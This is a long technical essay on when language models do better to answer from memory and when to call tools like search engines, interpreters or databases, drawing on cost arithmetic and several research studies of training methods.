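Developers can avoid both search fees and dependence on outside websites by training with a simulated search engine. In *ZeroSearch*, a second language model receives the query and writes passages like those a search engine might return. It can write useful passages or deliberately poor ones, and the share of poor ones increases during training. The developer must pay for processors to run the second model, but these cost far less than real searches in the comparison described earlier. Models trained with a seven-billion-parameter simulator performed about as well as those trained with a real search engine, and models trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator performed better.

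Self-search reinforcement learning, or SSRL, removes the second model as well. The model in training writes the query and then the passages from its own weights. It can practise breaking a question into searches and combining the results, and later use the same format with a real search engine. But its simulated searches can't supply facts that its weights lack, and finding such facts is the main reason to search.

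Other methods apply the idea to tools other than search. *Tool Learning Needs Nothing More Than A Free 8B Language Model* (2026) uses open models with as few as eight billion parameters to generate the tasks, simulate the users and tools, and grade the attempts. *CacheRL* instead saves tool results and reuses them during training. It reports 92% step accuracy for its small models on tasks with several calls, compared with 94% for GPT-5. The small models also learned from examples produced with larger models, so this comparison doesn't show how much reusing tool results helped.

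A simulated search engine may teach habits that work badly with a real one. The language model simulating the search can often guess what a vague query means and write a neat passage that answers it, whereas a real search might return pages about something else. Training then does little to encourage precise queries. Real pages can also be out of date, contradict each other or fail to load, and a model that rarely encounters these problems in training may not learn to check for them.

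The simulator may also invent facts. Masking prevents the model from learning to reproduce the simulated passages, and checking the final answer against a reliable reference denies a reward to any rollout that an invented fact has led to a wrong answer. This protection is weaker if a language model also does the grading, because the grader may make the same factual error as the simulator and reward the rollout for relying on a false passage.

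### Which costs reach the training signal

Ordinary training registers few of these costs. The fine-tuning loss doesn't include the cost of carrying out the calls in a transcript, so a transcript with ten predictable searches can have a low average loss. An outcome-only reward registers a cost only if it changes whether the final answer is right:

| Cost | Effect on an outcome-only reward |
|---|---|
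| Tokens of requests and results, including repeated reading | None, unless the rollout runs out of room before answering |
| Search and code-execution fees | None |
| Waiting | None, unless a time limit ends the rollout |
| A failed or misleading result | Lowers the reward only if the final answer is wrong |
| Extra rollouts and idle processors during training | None |

Ye and colleagues suggest that this kind of training is why removable calls were about as common in their larger model as in their smaller one.

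Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each tool call, but if the penalty is flat, the total deduction depends only on the number of calls. A one-line answer from an interpreter and a 125,000-token paper would lower the reward equally, although at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price, reading the paper once costs 25 cents and reading the line costs almost nothing.

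## When a call is worth its price

A search that costs a cent or two is worth paying for if it turns a likely mistake into a right answer, but not if the model would have been right anyway. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a rule that weighs the extra chance of a right answer against the extra cost of the call.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer is worth $R$ and a wrong one is worth nothing. The model is right with probability $p_{\text{mem}}$ if it answers from memory and $p_{\text{tool}}$ if it makes a call. Answering costs $C_{\text{mem}}$ or $C_{\text{tool}}$, which could be a number of tokens, seconds or calls, and a cost weight $\lambda$ converts this cost into the same units as the reward. On average, the two choices are worth:

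$$\text{memory: } R\,p_{\text{mem}} - \lambda C_{\text{mem}} \qquad \text{call: } R\,p_{\text{tool}} - \lambda C_{\text{tool}}$$

The call is the better choice if its value is higher, which means that

$$R\,(p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{mem}}) > \lambda\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{mem}})$$

The difference between the two probabilities is the reliability gain. Dividing both sides by $R$ gives the smallest gain that justifies the call.

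If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each call has a price of 0.05, a call is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.05. A call that raises it from 0.97 to 0.99 gains 0.02, so it lowers the expected reward by 0.03. A call that raises it from 0.40 to 0.85 gains 0.45, nine times its price. If the model is already right more than 95% of the time, no call is worth making, because even a perfect tool would add less than 0.05. The same test applies to each further call, so if a second search would only raise the chance from 0.85 to 0.88, the model should stop after the first.

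The same calculation works in money. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, a search followed by reading one average web page costs about 1.5 cents. If a right answer is worth 30 cents, the smallest worthwhile gain is 1.5/30, or 0.05 again. If it is worth $10, a gain of 0.0015 is enough. When a wrong answer does harm, $R$ also includes the cost of that harm, because a call that prevents the mistake prevents the harm too. So a model that is right about drug doses 97% of the time should probably still check them.

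Zeng and colleagues also trained models with a penalty of 0.05 per call, but their reward differed slightly from the formula. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and they deducted the penalty only from right answers. Because a right answer earned 2 more than a wrong one before the penalty, a single call had to raise the chance of a right answer by only about 0.025 to be worthwhile.

Applying the rule requires knowing the two probabilities, which models often misjudge. If the cost weight is zero, any call that helps at all is worth making under the rule.

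### How much calls help on easy and hard questions

Zeng and colleagues gave several models GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems, with and without a Python interpreter. They called a problem simple for a given model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without the interpreter, and complex otherwise. For six leading models, offering the interpreter raised average accuracy on complex problems from 16.4% to 46.0%. On simple problems it lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 86.4%, a loss even before counting calling costs.

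These averages probably exaggerate both effects. If the same eight attempts determined both a problem's group and its score without tools, as the description suggests, then some problems were in the complex group only because the model had been unlucky, and their scores would have improved on a second try without any tool. Some of the scores also look wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only about 36% of these grade-school problems right without tools, which suggests that the prompt or the scoring was faulty. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on simple problems while making only one call for every ten of them, so merely adding the tool's instructions to the prompt may have caused some of the loss.

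A second test avoids most of the sorting problem. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools, which gives a precise estimate of $p_{\text{mem}}$, and eight separate times with tools. Tools helped Qwen3-8B most on questions it got right 20% to 40% of the time without them. Above about 80%, tools made it less accurate. So under the rule, this model should, on average, answer questions above that level from memory, even if calls were free.

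Making more calls doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures the computation used by attempts that combine reasoning with tools, and finds that attempts using more computation were less likely to be right. Hard questions probably explain part of this, since they lead to both more calls and more mistakes.

### Popular facts and rare ones

For factual questions, an early study used the popularity of a question's subject to predict when a call would help. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, then tested ten models from that period with and without a passage retrieved from Wikipedia.

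The models knew much more about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a six-billion-parameter model got about 15% right, and GPT-3, the largest model in the study, got only 19%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with a retriever did better than GPT-3 alone on these questions.

Retrieval also caused mistakes. The table shows how GPT-3 did on the whole set:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
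|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Always retrieving raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, a gain only slightly above the price of 0.05 per call. If the software had known in advance which answers retrieval would correct, it could have reached 51% while making calls for only 17% of all questions. Bad passages were the main cause of the new mistakes. The retrieved passage contained the answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but for only 14% of those it turned from right to wrong.

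Mallen and colleagues got part of the way to that 51% by retrieving text only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold, which they chose separately for each type of question. The best version, which also used some background passages generated from GPT-3's memory, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. The threshold halved the cost of using GPT-3. It did little for small models, which could answer so few questions from memory that the software almost always had to retrieve text.

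Those models are now old, and newer ones store much more. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated two reasons for a wrong answer. The weights may not hold the fact, or they may hold it but the model fails to produce it when asked. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the point where the fact appeared, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the text, two of them reversed. A model might store the fact that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, for example, but fail when asked which band played its first concert there.

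A call can help even when a model's weights hold the answer, because the model may fail to recall it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without writing out any reasoning. In leading models, the gap between popular and rare facts was only a few points for storage but often more than 25 points for recall.

The difference between storage and recall is partly due to the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of the two storage tests, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. The surrounding text may also have made some answers easier to guess. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change, so their results don't cover recent or changing facts.

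When the models reasoned first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, so the operator has a third option besides answering at once and searching. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, a search and a page cost 1.5 cents, the same as 1,500 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning is therefore cheaper than searching if it brings back the fact within a few hundred tokens, but not if it takes several thousand, in which case searching is probably also more reliable.

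### Costs over a model's working life

The break-even rule applies to each question separately and assumes the contents of the weights are fixed. But a developer also has to decide which facts to store in the weights. The following extension is not part of Zeng and colleagues' theory, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose storing a fact in the weights costs $S$ once, and each revision costs $V$. The fact changes $r$ times a year, the model stays in use for $T$ years, and people ask about the fact $n$ times a year. Looking it up costs $c$ each time. Editing a datastore is so cheap by comparison that it can be left out. If both routes are equally reliable, the total costs are:

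$$\text{memory: } S + rTV \qquad \text{calls: } nTc$$

They are equal when the number of questions per year is

$$n^* = \frac{S/T + rV}{c}$$

Above this number memory is cheaper, and below it calls are cheaper.

Allen-Zhu and Li's training run gives a rough idea of $S$. It stored six facts about each of ten million people and took about 13,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, that comes to about 0.04 cents per fact. A much larger model needs more computation for each token of training text, and if it needs 100 times as much, storing a fact costs about 4 cents. Suppose also that the model is in use for two years, that a call costs 1.5 cents, and that revising a fact after training costs $3, including tests to make sure that the change hasn't damaged anything else. The break-even points are then:

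| How often the fact changes | Memory is cheaper above |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.3 questions a year |
| Once in two years | 101 questions a year |
| Every month | 2,401 questions a year |
| Every day | 73,001 questions a year |

How often a fact changes matters most because revisions are so expensive in this example. Revising many facts in a single training run might cut the cost to 3 cents per revision, which would lower the break-even point for a fact that changes monthly to about 25 questions a year. If a fact changes daily, the stored version could be out of date before training and testing finish, which may be a bigger problem than cost.

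The number of facts matters too. A service might answer a million questions a year about a catalogue of facts that never change. Looking up every answer would cost $15,000 a year, whatever the size of the catalogue. Storing the facts in the model would cost 2 cents per fact each year, or $2,000 for 100,000 facts and $200,000 for ten million. The costs are equal at 750,000 facts. In practice, people ask about some facts far more than others, so the cheapest arrangement is to store the popular ones and look up the rest.

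Storing large collections of facts in the model also increases the compute needed to run it. At 3.9 parameters per fact, another billion facts would take 3.9 billion parameters, so a seven-billion-parameter model with no spare capacity would have to grow by more than half. If it uses all its weights for every token, the compute per token would rise by roughly the same proportion, even in answers unrelated to the new facts.

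Differences in reliability also shift the break-even point. Suppose the model recalls a stored fact correctly 97% of the time, a search returns it correctly 99% of the time, and a right answer is worth 30 cents. The extra reliability is then worth 0.6 cents per question, which lowers the effective price of a search from 1.5 cents to 0.9 cents and would raise every number in the table by two-thirds.

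Operators who rent a model from another company only need to consider the price of each answer, because the developer has already paid to store the facts in the weights. If a fact is missing from the weights, the operator usually has to use a tool or put the fact in the prompt.

### Why computation is different

Thinking longer can't supply an arbitrary fact that a model never learned. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove a general version of this using a random function, whose output has no pattern to work out. A model without access to the function has to guess its output, and the chance of success halves with every extra bit of output. They suggest that search similarly helps by supplying text the model would otherwise have to guess.

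This proof doesn't explain why an interpreter helps with mathematics, where the question already determines the answer. A model could in principle carry out any program's steps in words. Lin and Xu's argument for computation is about the length of doing so:

1. Some procedures are short when written as code, and the code stays the same length however many steps it runs.
2. If the model carries out the same procedure in words, it has to write out the steps, so the text grows with the size of the problem.
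3. Every model has a limit on the number of tokens it can use.

Therefore, for any token limit, some problems are so large that the procedure fits only as code. Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible if the model has some chance of producing an attempt that uses it within the limit. A model with an interpreter can use every text strategy by not calling the tool, and it can also use strategies that are too long to write out.

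One of their examples shows how large the difference can be. A polygon has $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of a different length $b$, and its corners lie on a circle of radius $a + b$. For how many pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers between 1 and 100, can such a polygon exist? The model reasoned in words until it had an equation in $x = a/(a+b)$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

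The model then wrote a program of fewer than 30 lines, perhaps 300 tokens, which checked all 10,000 pairs for a solution and printed the correct answer, 940. Checking the pairs in words, even at only 40 tokens each, would have taken 400,000 tokens. Lin and Xu's limit was 16,384 tokens, or about 1.6 per pair.

#### What the experiments found

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They compared it with a text-only model on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and on 512 of the hardest problems in a collection called Omni-MATH. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts:

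| Test | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with code | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

In 256 attempts, 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems were solved only by the model with code, and 1.8% only by the text-only model.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the interpreter. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model with reinforcement learning, but they label the text-only model in these results only as Qwen3 8B. If it had no such training, the training could explain part of the difference. This matters more for single attempts than for 256, because Yue and colleagues found earlier that reinforcement learning on text alone mostly improves single attempts, and that the original model can catch up when both get many attempts.

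Code also helped on problems that seemed to need insight more than calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suited a standard algorithm. On the least suitable problems, the model with code solved about 9 percentage points more in 256 attempts than the model without code. On one of them, it proposed $\sqrt{3}$ as the answer, tested other cases numerically, and then found a proof in words. Such experiments can take many separate calculations, so the argument about length also applies to some problems that don't look like computation.

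#### Testing the argument

The first premise, that code stays short, holds only when the data is already available to the program or follows from a simple rule. Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns by a single library call. The call takes a few tokens, but the equations contain a million coefficients, which would exceed most token limits if the user typed them into the prompt. The problem is milder for multiplication, where the program has to contain both numbers and so grows with the number of digits, while the working for long multiplication on paper grows with the square of that number. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers on paper involves 225 products of single digits.

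The second premise fails when a model can carry out several steps without writing them down, as Bai and colleagues' small network did with four-digit multiplication. The problem may also have a shorter solution. In the polygon equation, the left side minus $\pi$ approaches $(n-6)\pi/6$ as $x$ approaches 0, and $(m-6)\pi/6$ as $x$ approaches 1. If one of $m$ and $n$ is below 6 and the other is above it, these limits have opposite signs, so there must be a solution in between. There are 5 × 94 × 2 = 940 such pairs, and a little more algebra rules out all the others. A model that uses this argument needs a few hundred words and no code. Lin and Xu's theorem rules out one strategy within a given token limit, but another may still solve the problem.

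The third premise is true of every model, but the limit varies, and the operator often chooses it. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), software can stop a Qwen3 model's reasoning at any chosen length and insert an instruction to answer. A tight limit can make a capable model look weak. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on grade-school problems with and without written reasoning. With a limit of 512 tokens, reasoning reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 60.0% because the model often reached the limit before it finished. With 2,048 tokens, both methods scored 92.5%, though on only 40 problems.

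Harder problems need more tokens. In *SwiReasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored 38.75% on AIME 2024 when its text-only answers were about 7,100 tokens long, compared with 63.3% under Lin and Xu's limit of 16,384. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole difference. But extra tokens clearly helped GPT-5 in Kreitner and colleagues' multiplication test. A higher limit would therefore probably remove some of the advantage that Lin and Xu measured.

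A higher output limit lets a model work through larger problems in text, but the case for code remains strong because text is expensive and prone to errors. A model that can write a million tokens has room to check all 10,000 polygon pairs in words. At $10 per million output tokens, this would cost $4, compared with 0.3 cents for writing the program. If the model checks each pair correctly 99.99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes.

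For computation, calling a tool can cost less than working without one, which makes the extra cost of calling in the break-even rule negative. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, the 8,749 tokens that GPT-5 needed per multiplication would cost 8.7 cents. A line of code costs almost nothing to write, and a new session in OpenAI's smallest container costs 3 cents, so the call saves about 5.7 cents. If a right answer is worth 30 cents, the call would be worth making even if it lowered the chance of a right answer by up to 19 percentage points. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* also reports that tools made reasoning more efficient across several domains and reduced overthinking.

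### What the rule predicts

If models called tools only when it paid, their behaviour would follow a pattern like this:

| Fact, task or setting | Cheaper or better choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact that rarely changes | Memory | Recall is reliable, and many answers share the cost of storage |
| Rarely mentioned fact | Call | Recall is poor |
| Price, office-holder or other changing fact | Call | Each revision of the weights costs money |
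| Large catalogue with few questions per entry | Call | Storage grows with every entry |
| Short calculation | Memory | The model is usually right and needs few tokens |
| Long exact calculation or search through many cases | Call | Written steps are expensive and errors build up |
| Answer where a mistake does serious harm | Call | Even a small gain in reliability is valuable |
| Many facts needed during reasoning | Mostly memory | Fees and delays add up |
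| Slow tool | Memory, unless recall is poor | Waiting adds to the price |
| Tool that often misleads | Memory, unless recall is poor | The gain may be negative |

The choice to search is less clear-cut than it appears in the table when reasoning uses many facts. Suppose an argument depends on 20 facts, and one mistake ruins it. If the model recalls each fact correctly 97% of the time, it gets all of them right only 54% of the time. Searches that are 99% reliable raise this to 82%, so 2 more points of accuracy per fact add about 27 points for the whole argument. But 20 searches at 1.5 cents each cost 30 cents, before counting the cost of rereading earlier results, so they pay off only if a right answer is worth more than about $1.10. It would usually be better to look up the two or three least certain facts and recall the others.

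Some facts also help the model decide what to do next. A programmer who has never heard of a certain sorting function may write one from scratch, without realising they could look it up. Likewise, a model that doesn't recognise a standard equation may never search for its solution. The rule compares two ways of getting a fact that the model already knows it needs, so it understates the value of having such facts in the weights.

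A slow tool raises the cost of a call. Suppose a voice assistant's searches take three seconds, and its operator estimates that each second of silence costs one cent in lost customers. A search then costs 4.5 cents instead of 1.5. If a right answer is worth 30 cents, a search must now raise the chance of a right answer by at least 0.15, up from 0.05, to be worthwhile. A search that raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.85 is still worthwhile, but many smaller improvements no longer justify the cost.

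The value of calling an unreliable tool depends largely on whether the model can detect a failed call. Suppose a tool fails 20% of the time. If it returns an error message when it fails, the model can fall back on memory, so the call still provides 80% of its usual gain. The gain of 0.45 from raising accuracy from 0.40 to 0.85 would shrink to 0.36. But if the tool returns a convincing wrong answer and the model accepts it, a search that is otherwise 99% reliable would give the right answer only 79% of the time. Looking up a fact that the model recalls 97% of the time would then lower accuracy. The same tool would still help with the fact that the model recalls only 40% of the time, raising the chance of a right answer to 68%.

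## Why training on text produces memorizing in some cases and lookup in others

The next-token training loss doesn't include the fees or delays of tool calls, so training doesn't account for whether a call's benefit justifies them. If the training text contains a call, the model is trained to predict the words of the request like any other text.

Training strengthens any internal method that helps predict the next token. Suppose a biography gives a woman's birthplace in its first paragraph and mentions it again a page later. A model can predict the second mention by copying the first or by recalling the town from its weights. Each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so training mostly strengthens the method that is already closer to working. Once that method predicts the town well, little loss remains, so the other method gets little further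 training.

A tool's result also becomes part of the context, so using it requires the same kind of copying. A model that has learned to copy from earlier text can use what a search returns, but one that relies on its weights may ignore it.

### When memorizing overtakes copying

Researchers call the use of information from the prompt in-context learning, and the use of information stored in the weights in-weight learning. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, built a simple mathematical model of how the two compete. The task is to label an item after seeing a few other items with their labels. One part of the model, $g$, memorizes a label for each item and ignores the context. Another part, $h$, copies labels from the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the one in question. A third, $\alpha$, sets how much each part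 counts:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + (1-\alpha(\tilde{x}))\,h(\tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the item and $\tilde{x}$ is the item together with its context. Training adjusts all three parts. Chan and colleagues prove that, with standard training methods, the average loss approaches that of a model that uses the better part for each input.

The memorizing part improves each time an item reappears. If there are $C$ possible labels and the item has appeared $N$ times, its loss is above the lowest possible level by about

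$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}$$

With ten labels, this excess is about 1.04 after 10 appearances, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The copying part can label an item that has never appeared before, as long as the context contains a similar one, but misleading items in the context limit its accuracy. Chan and colleagues' illustrative settings put eight items in the context. The loss from copying is then at least 0.028 if one item has the wrong label and 0.127 if four do. The loss from memorizing falls below these minimums after roughly 1,900 appearances in the first case and 200 in the second.

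Longer training can bring memorizing back. Early on, most items are new, so copying works better. Later, the same items repeat, the memorizing part catches up, and the model shifts towards it.

Chan and colleagues tested this on small transformers that sorted points into ten classes, five common and five rare. Before each point, the network saw one labelled example, which came from the point's class 90% of the time. At test time, they changed the labels to see whether a network copied the new label from the context or gave the old one from memory.

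Copying appeared in networks trained on less data and disappeared as the dataset grew towards a million points. It disappeared sooner for the common classes, so for a while the same network memorized the common classes and copied for the rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, copying lasted longer. When the points were so noisy that memorizing never worked well, copying didn't disappear.

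The pattern was similar with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, which Chan and colleagues split into 20 common classes and 1,603 rare ones. The networks copied only for the rare characters, and later lost that ability too. A rare character took 100,000 training steps to appear about 200 times, but a common one took only about 200 steps.

Some results don't fit the theory neatly. With very noisy images, the networks stopped copying even though memorizing never became more accurate. In another test, the context always contained a matching example, and both methods could reach perfect accuracy. Copying lasted for millions of training steps on the artificial points, and on Omniglot it weakened but didn't disappear. Longer training therefore favours memorizing most clearly when memorizing ends up more accurate. If the two methods are equally accurate, the outcome may depend on which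 is easier to learn.

Irrelevant context also makes copying harder to learn. The networks learned to copy when all four examples in the context were relevant, but never when only one was. A retriever that returns mostly useless passages during training might have a similar effect.

How facts vary also matters. Suppose an item has two possible labels, and the less common one applies with probability $p < 1/2$. If the context and the right answer always change together, as when a search result shows today's price and the question asks for it, copying the label from the context is never wrong, while memorizing the usual label is wrong with probability $p$. If they vary independently, as when two records contain separate errors, memorizing is still wrong with probability $p$, but copying is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.1$, memorizing is wrong 10% of the time and copying 18%.

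Chan and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a real language model, Google's 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano 1. They fine-tuned it on eight invented facts about where people live, half with real names and cities and half with random strings of letters. The model learned to recall six of the eight. They then gave both the original and fine-tuned versions prompts stating that the person lived in an imaginary city, Kjheergg, and asked where the person lived. The original model answered Kjheergg all eight times. The fine-tuned model answered Kjheergg four times, the memorized city twice, and a name from neither the prompt nor the training data twice.

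Eight questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the fine-tuned model nearly always copied when the prompt named Toronto instead. But the test shows that memorizing a fact can make a model ignore a statement that contradicts it. A search result that corrects an outdated fact is one such statement.

### Learning to query a database

Houliston and colleagues trained the same kind of small transformer to answer questions about invented people either from memory or by lookup. The networks had two layers and between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. In the memory condition, the training text went straight from a question, such as when Kenny McRoy was born, to an answer with the date. In the tool condition, the network first had to write a request such as `FIND birth_date FOR Kenny McRoy`. A database returned the date, and the network repeated it in its answer.

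For each number of facts, they looked for the smallest network that could answer at least 95% of the questions, averaging over ten runs. In the memory condition, the minimum number of parameters was close to

$$P \approx 8.14\,F + 5{,}171$$

where $F$ is the number of facts. This gives about 13,300 parameters for 1,000 facts and 86,600 for 10,000. The minimum also rose at first in the tool condition, but it levelled off at about 1,000 facts and then stayed nearly constant.

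Houliston and colleagues connected the trained tool networks to databases of facts that had not appeared in training. Networks trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse than a program that gives the same answer to every question. They had memorized their training facts, even though they had practised making calls throughout training. Networks trained on more facts queried the new databases with stable accuracy, which means they had learned a general way of writing requests.

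Memorizing was probably easier than learning to look facts up when the database was small. Training ran for up to 100,000 steps of 128 examples each, so a network could train on each of 1,000 facts about 12,800 times. Storing a few hundred facts also takes few parameters. A general method for writing requests takes the same number of parameters whatever the size of the database, so it needs fewer than memorizing only when there are enough facts.

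Related facts reduce the advantage of lookup, since the memorizing networks needed fewer parameters when relatives shared values. Requiring more accurate recall increases that advantage, because the networks then needed more parameters, and the increase was steeper for larger sets of facts.

#### How a fixed network can query a database of any size

Houliston and colleagues also prove that a transformer with only eight blocks can handle any number of names. A block is one round of attention followed by a feed-forward layer. For the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", their construction works roughly like this:

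1. The network compares the opening words with the question forms it knows. "Where was" tells it that the attribute is a birthplace.
2. It finds where the opening words end and where the question mark is. From the distance between them, it subtracts the length of the closing words, which gives the length of the name.
3. It writes the fixed start of a birthplace request.
4. It copies the name from the question one token at a time, and stops after the right number of tokens.
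5. It closes the request, waits for the database, and copies the returned value into an answer by a similar method.

The network doesn't need to recognise a name to copy it, so it can copy names it has never seen. With $|A|$ attributes, the construction needs at most on the order of $|A|^2$ parameters. Adding a million people to the database therefore requires no new parameters, though adding new kinds of question may.

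The proof assumes that every question follows a known form, that names stay below some maximum length, and that the database returns the right value. It shows only that suitable weights exist. The evidence that training can find a general method comes from the experiments, where finding one took about 1,000 facts.

### Teaching pretrained models facts or queries

Most developers start from a model that has already learned a language. Houliston and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison by fine-tuning SmolLM2 and Llama models, which had between 135 million and 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 facts. They trained each model until it answered at least 95% of the questions correctly. They checked whether training had damaged the model's other abilities with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage. They also measured drift, the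 average difference between the original and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities on 100 ordinary prompts.

| | Memorizing the facts | Learning to query |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | More for larger sets of facts | Fewer than 20, once the set was large enough |
| HellaSwag accuracy | Fell, most in small models; larger models also declined beyond about 10,000 facts | At least 98% of the original score in the runs on 500 facts |
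| Drift | Rose with the number of facts, most in small models | Below 0.04 in the runs on 500 facts |

Models that learned to query scored about the same on HellaSwag regardless of how many facts the database held. Most models that memorized came close to full recall within 30 to 40 steps, and much of their loss in HellaSwag accuracy had already happened by then. They needed many more steps to learn the last few percent of facts. Stopping slightly short of full recall would therefore not prevent most of the harm.

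Training models to query a database was sometimes unstable. Houliston and colleagues found that they should stop training soon after a model learned to use the database, before it lost other abilities.

*Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) reports less favourable results on forgetting. It tested models that learned tasks one after another, with or without tools. Models with tools learned new tasks better but could forget more of the earlier ones. Replay, which mixes earlier examples into later training, helped them learn to use the tools almost perfectly. The difference may arise because Houliston and colleagues taught a single kind of request in a few steps, while a series of tasks requires repeated changes to the weights.

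### Imitating calls and choosing to make them

In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, every training example in the tool condition contained a call and none in the memory condition did, so the models never had a choice between calling and recalling. The experiments show which internal method training develops in each condition, and how many parameters and training steps it takes. The title of the 2026 conference version, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, fairly describes the result about storage. But a model that could use either method might still answer from memory when it should call the tool, or call the tool when its memory would suffice.

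If the training text contains both direct answers and tool calls, next-token training teaches the model to imitate the mixture. Suppose 30% of the questions about birth dates are followed by a call, and nothing in the questions indicates which ones. The loss is then lowest if the model gives a call a probability of 30% every time, whether or not its weights hold the date. To teach a model to call a tool when its memory is weak, developers have to arrange the text so that calls appear mainly on questions where its memory is weak.

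### Keeping only the calls that help

*Toolformer* (2023) was an early attempt to arrange text in this way. Its developers had a language model propose calls at various places in ordinary text, ran the calls, and compared how well the model predicted the words that followed with and without the results. They kept a call only if its result lowered the loss by at least a set threshold $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{without result}} - L_{\text{with result}} \ge \tau$$

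They then fine-tuned the model on the text with these calls included.

Suppose the text contains the sentence "Upper Volta became Burkina Faso in 1984", and the model gives "1984" a probability of 5% on its own but 90% after a search. The search lowers the loss on that word by $\ln(0.90/0.05)$, or about 2.9, so a filter with a threshold of 1 keeps the call. If the next word is instead "Paris" and the search only raises its probability from 95% to 99%, the loss falls by 0.04 and the filter removes the call. When a call helps with only one word, a threshold of 1 rules it out if the model already gave that word a probability above about 37%, because even raising the probability to 100% would lower the loss by less than 1.

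The threshold therefore works somewhat like the price in the break-even rule, since it rejects calls that bring only a small gain. But it applies only while the developers prepare the training text. The same threshold also applies to a slow, expensive search and a free calculator, unless the developers set a separate one for each. And the filter depends on the memory of the model that proposed the calls, so a later model that knows more would learn from calls it doesn't need.

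The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) lists a gain of 14.7 points for Toolformer on tasks of filling in missing words. Toolformer's developers tested it on models of several sizes with a question-answering system, a calculator and a Wikipedia search engine. Models with fewer than about 775 million parameters did about equally well with and without tools, except for search, perhaps because it was easier to use. Larger models answered more questions from memory, but they also used tools better, so the gap between their results with and without tools remained large.

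### Leaving looked-up values out of the loss

Filtering tool calls affects what a model imitates, but ordinary pretraining has already stored in its weights many of the facts it could look up. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) reduced the pressure to memorize such facts by including lookups from the start of pretraining.

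They first had GPT-4o mark facts in 1,000 documents, then used the cleaned results to train a smaller model to mark the rest. This model processed about three billion tokens of Wikipedia and produced a database of 54.6 million facts. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, it inserted a request for Napoleon's birth date, followed by the value from the database, just before the date. The date then appeared twice, once as the result of the lookup and once in the original sentence.

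The training loss leaves out the first appearance:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. The value's second appearance still counts toward the loss, but the model can predict it by copying the first, so storing Napoleon's birth date in the weights would lower the loss very little. The model still has to learn to write the request, but the name and the kind of fact are usually clear from the sentence.

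#### What the masked loss changed

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 382 million parameters, with and without lookups, and measured their perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 7.7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 7.7 tokens. For the largest model, lookups lowered perplexity on new Wikipedia text from 7.7 to 6.3, even though the model had to write its own requests and some of them failed. The 6.3 figure leaves out the words of the requests. A measure that counts them but leaves out the returned values gave 6.1.

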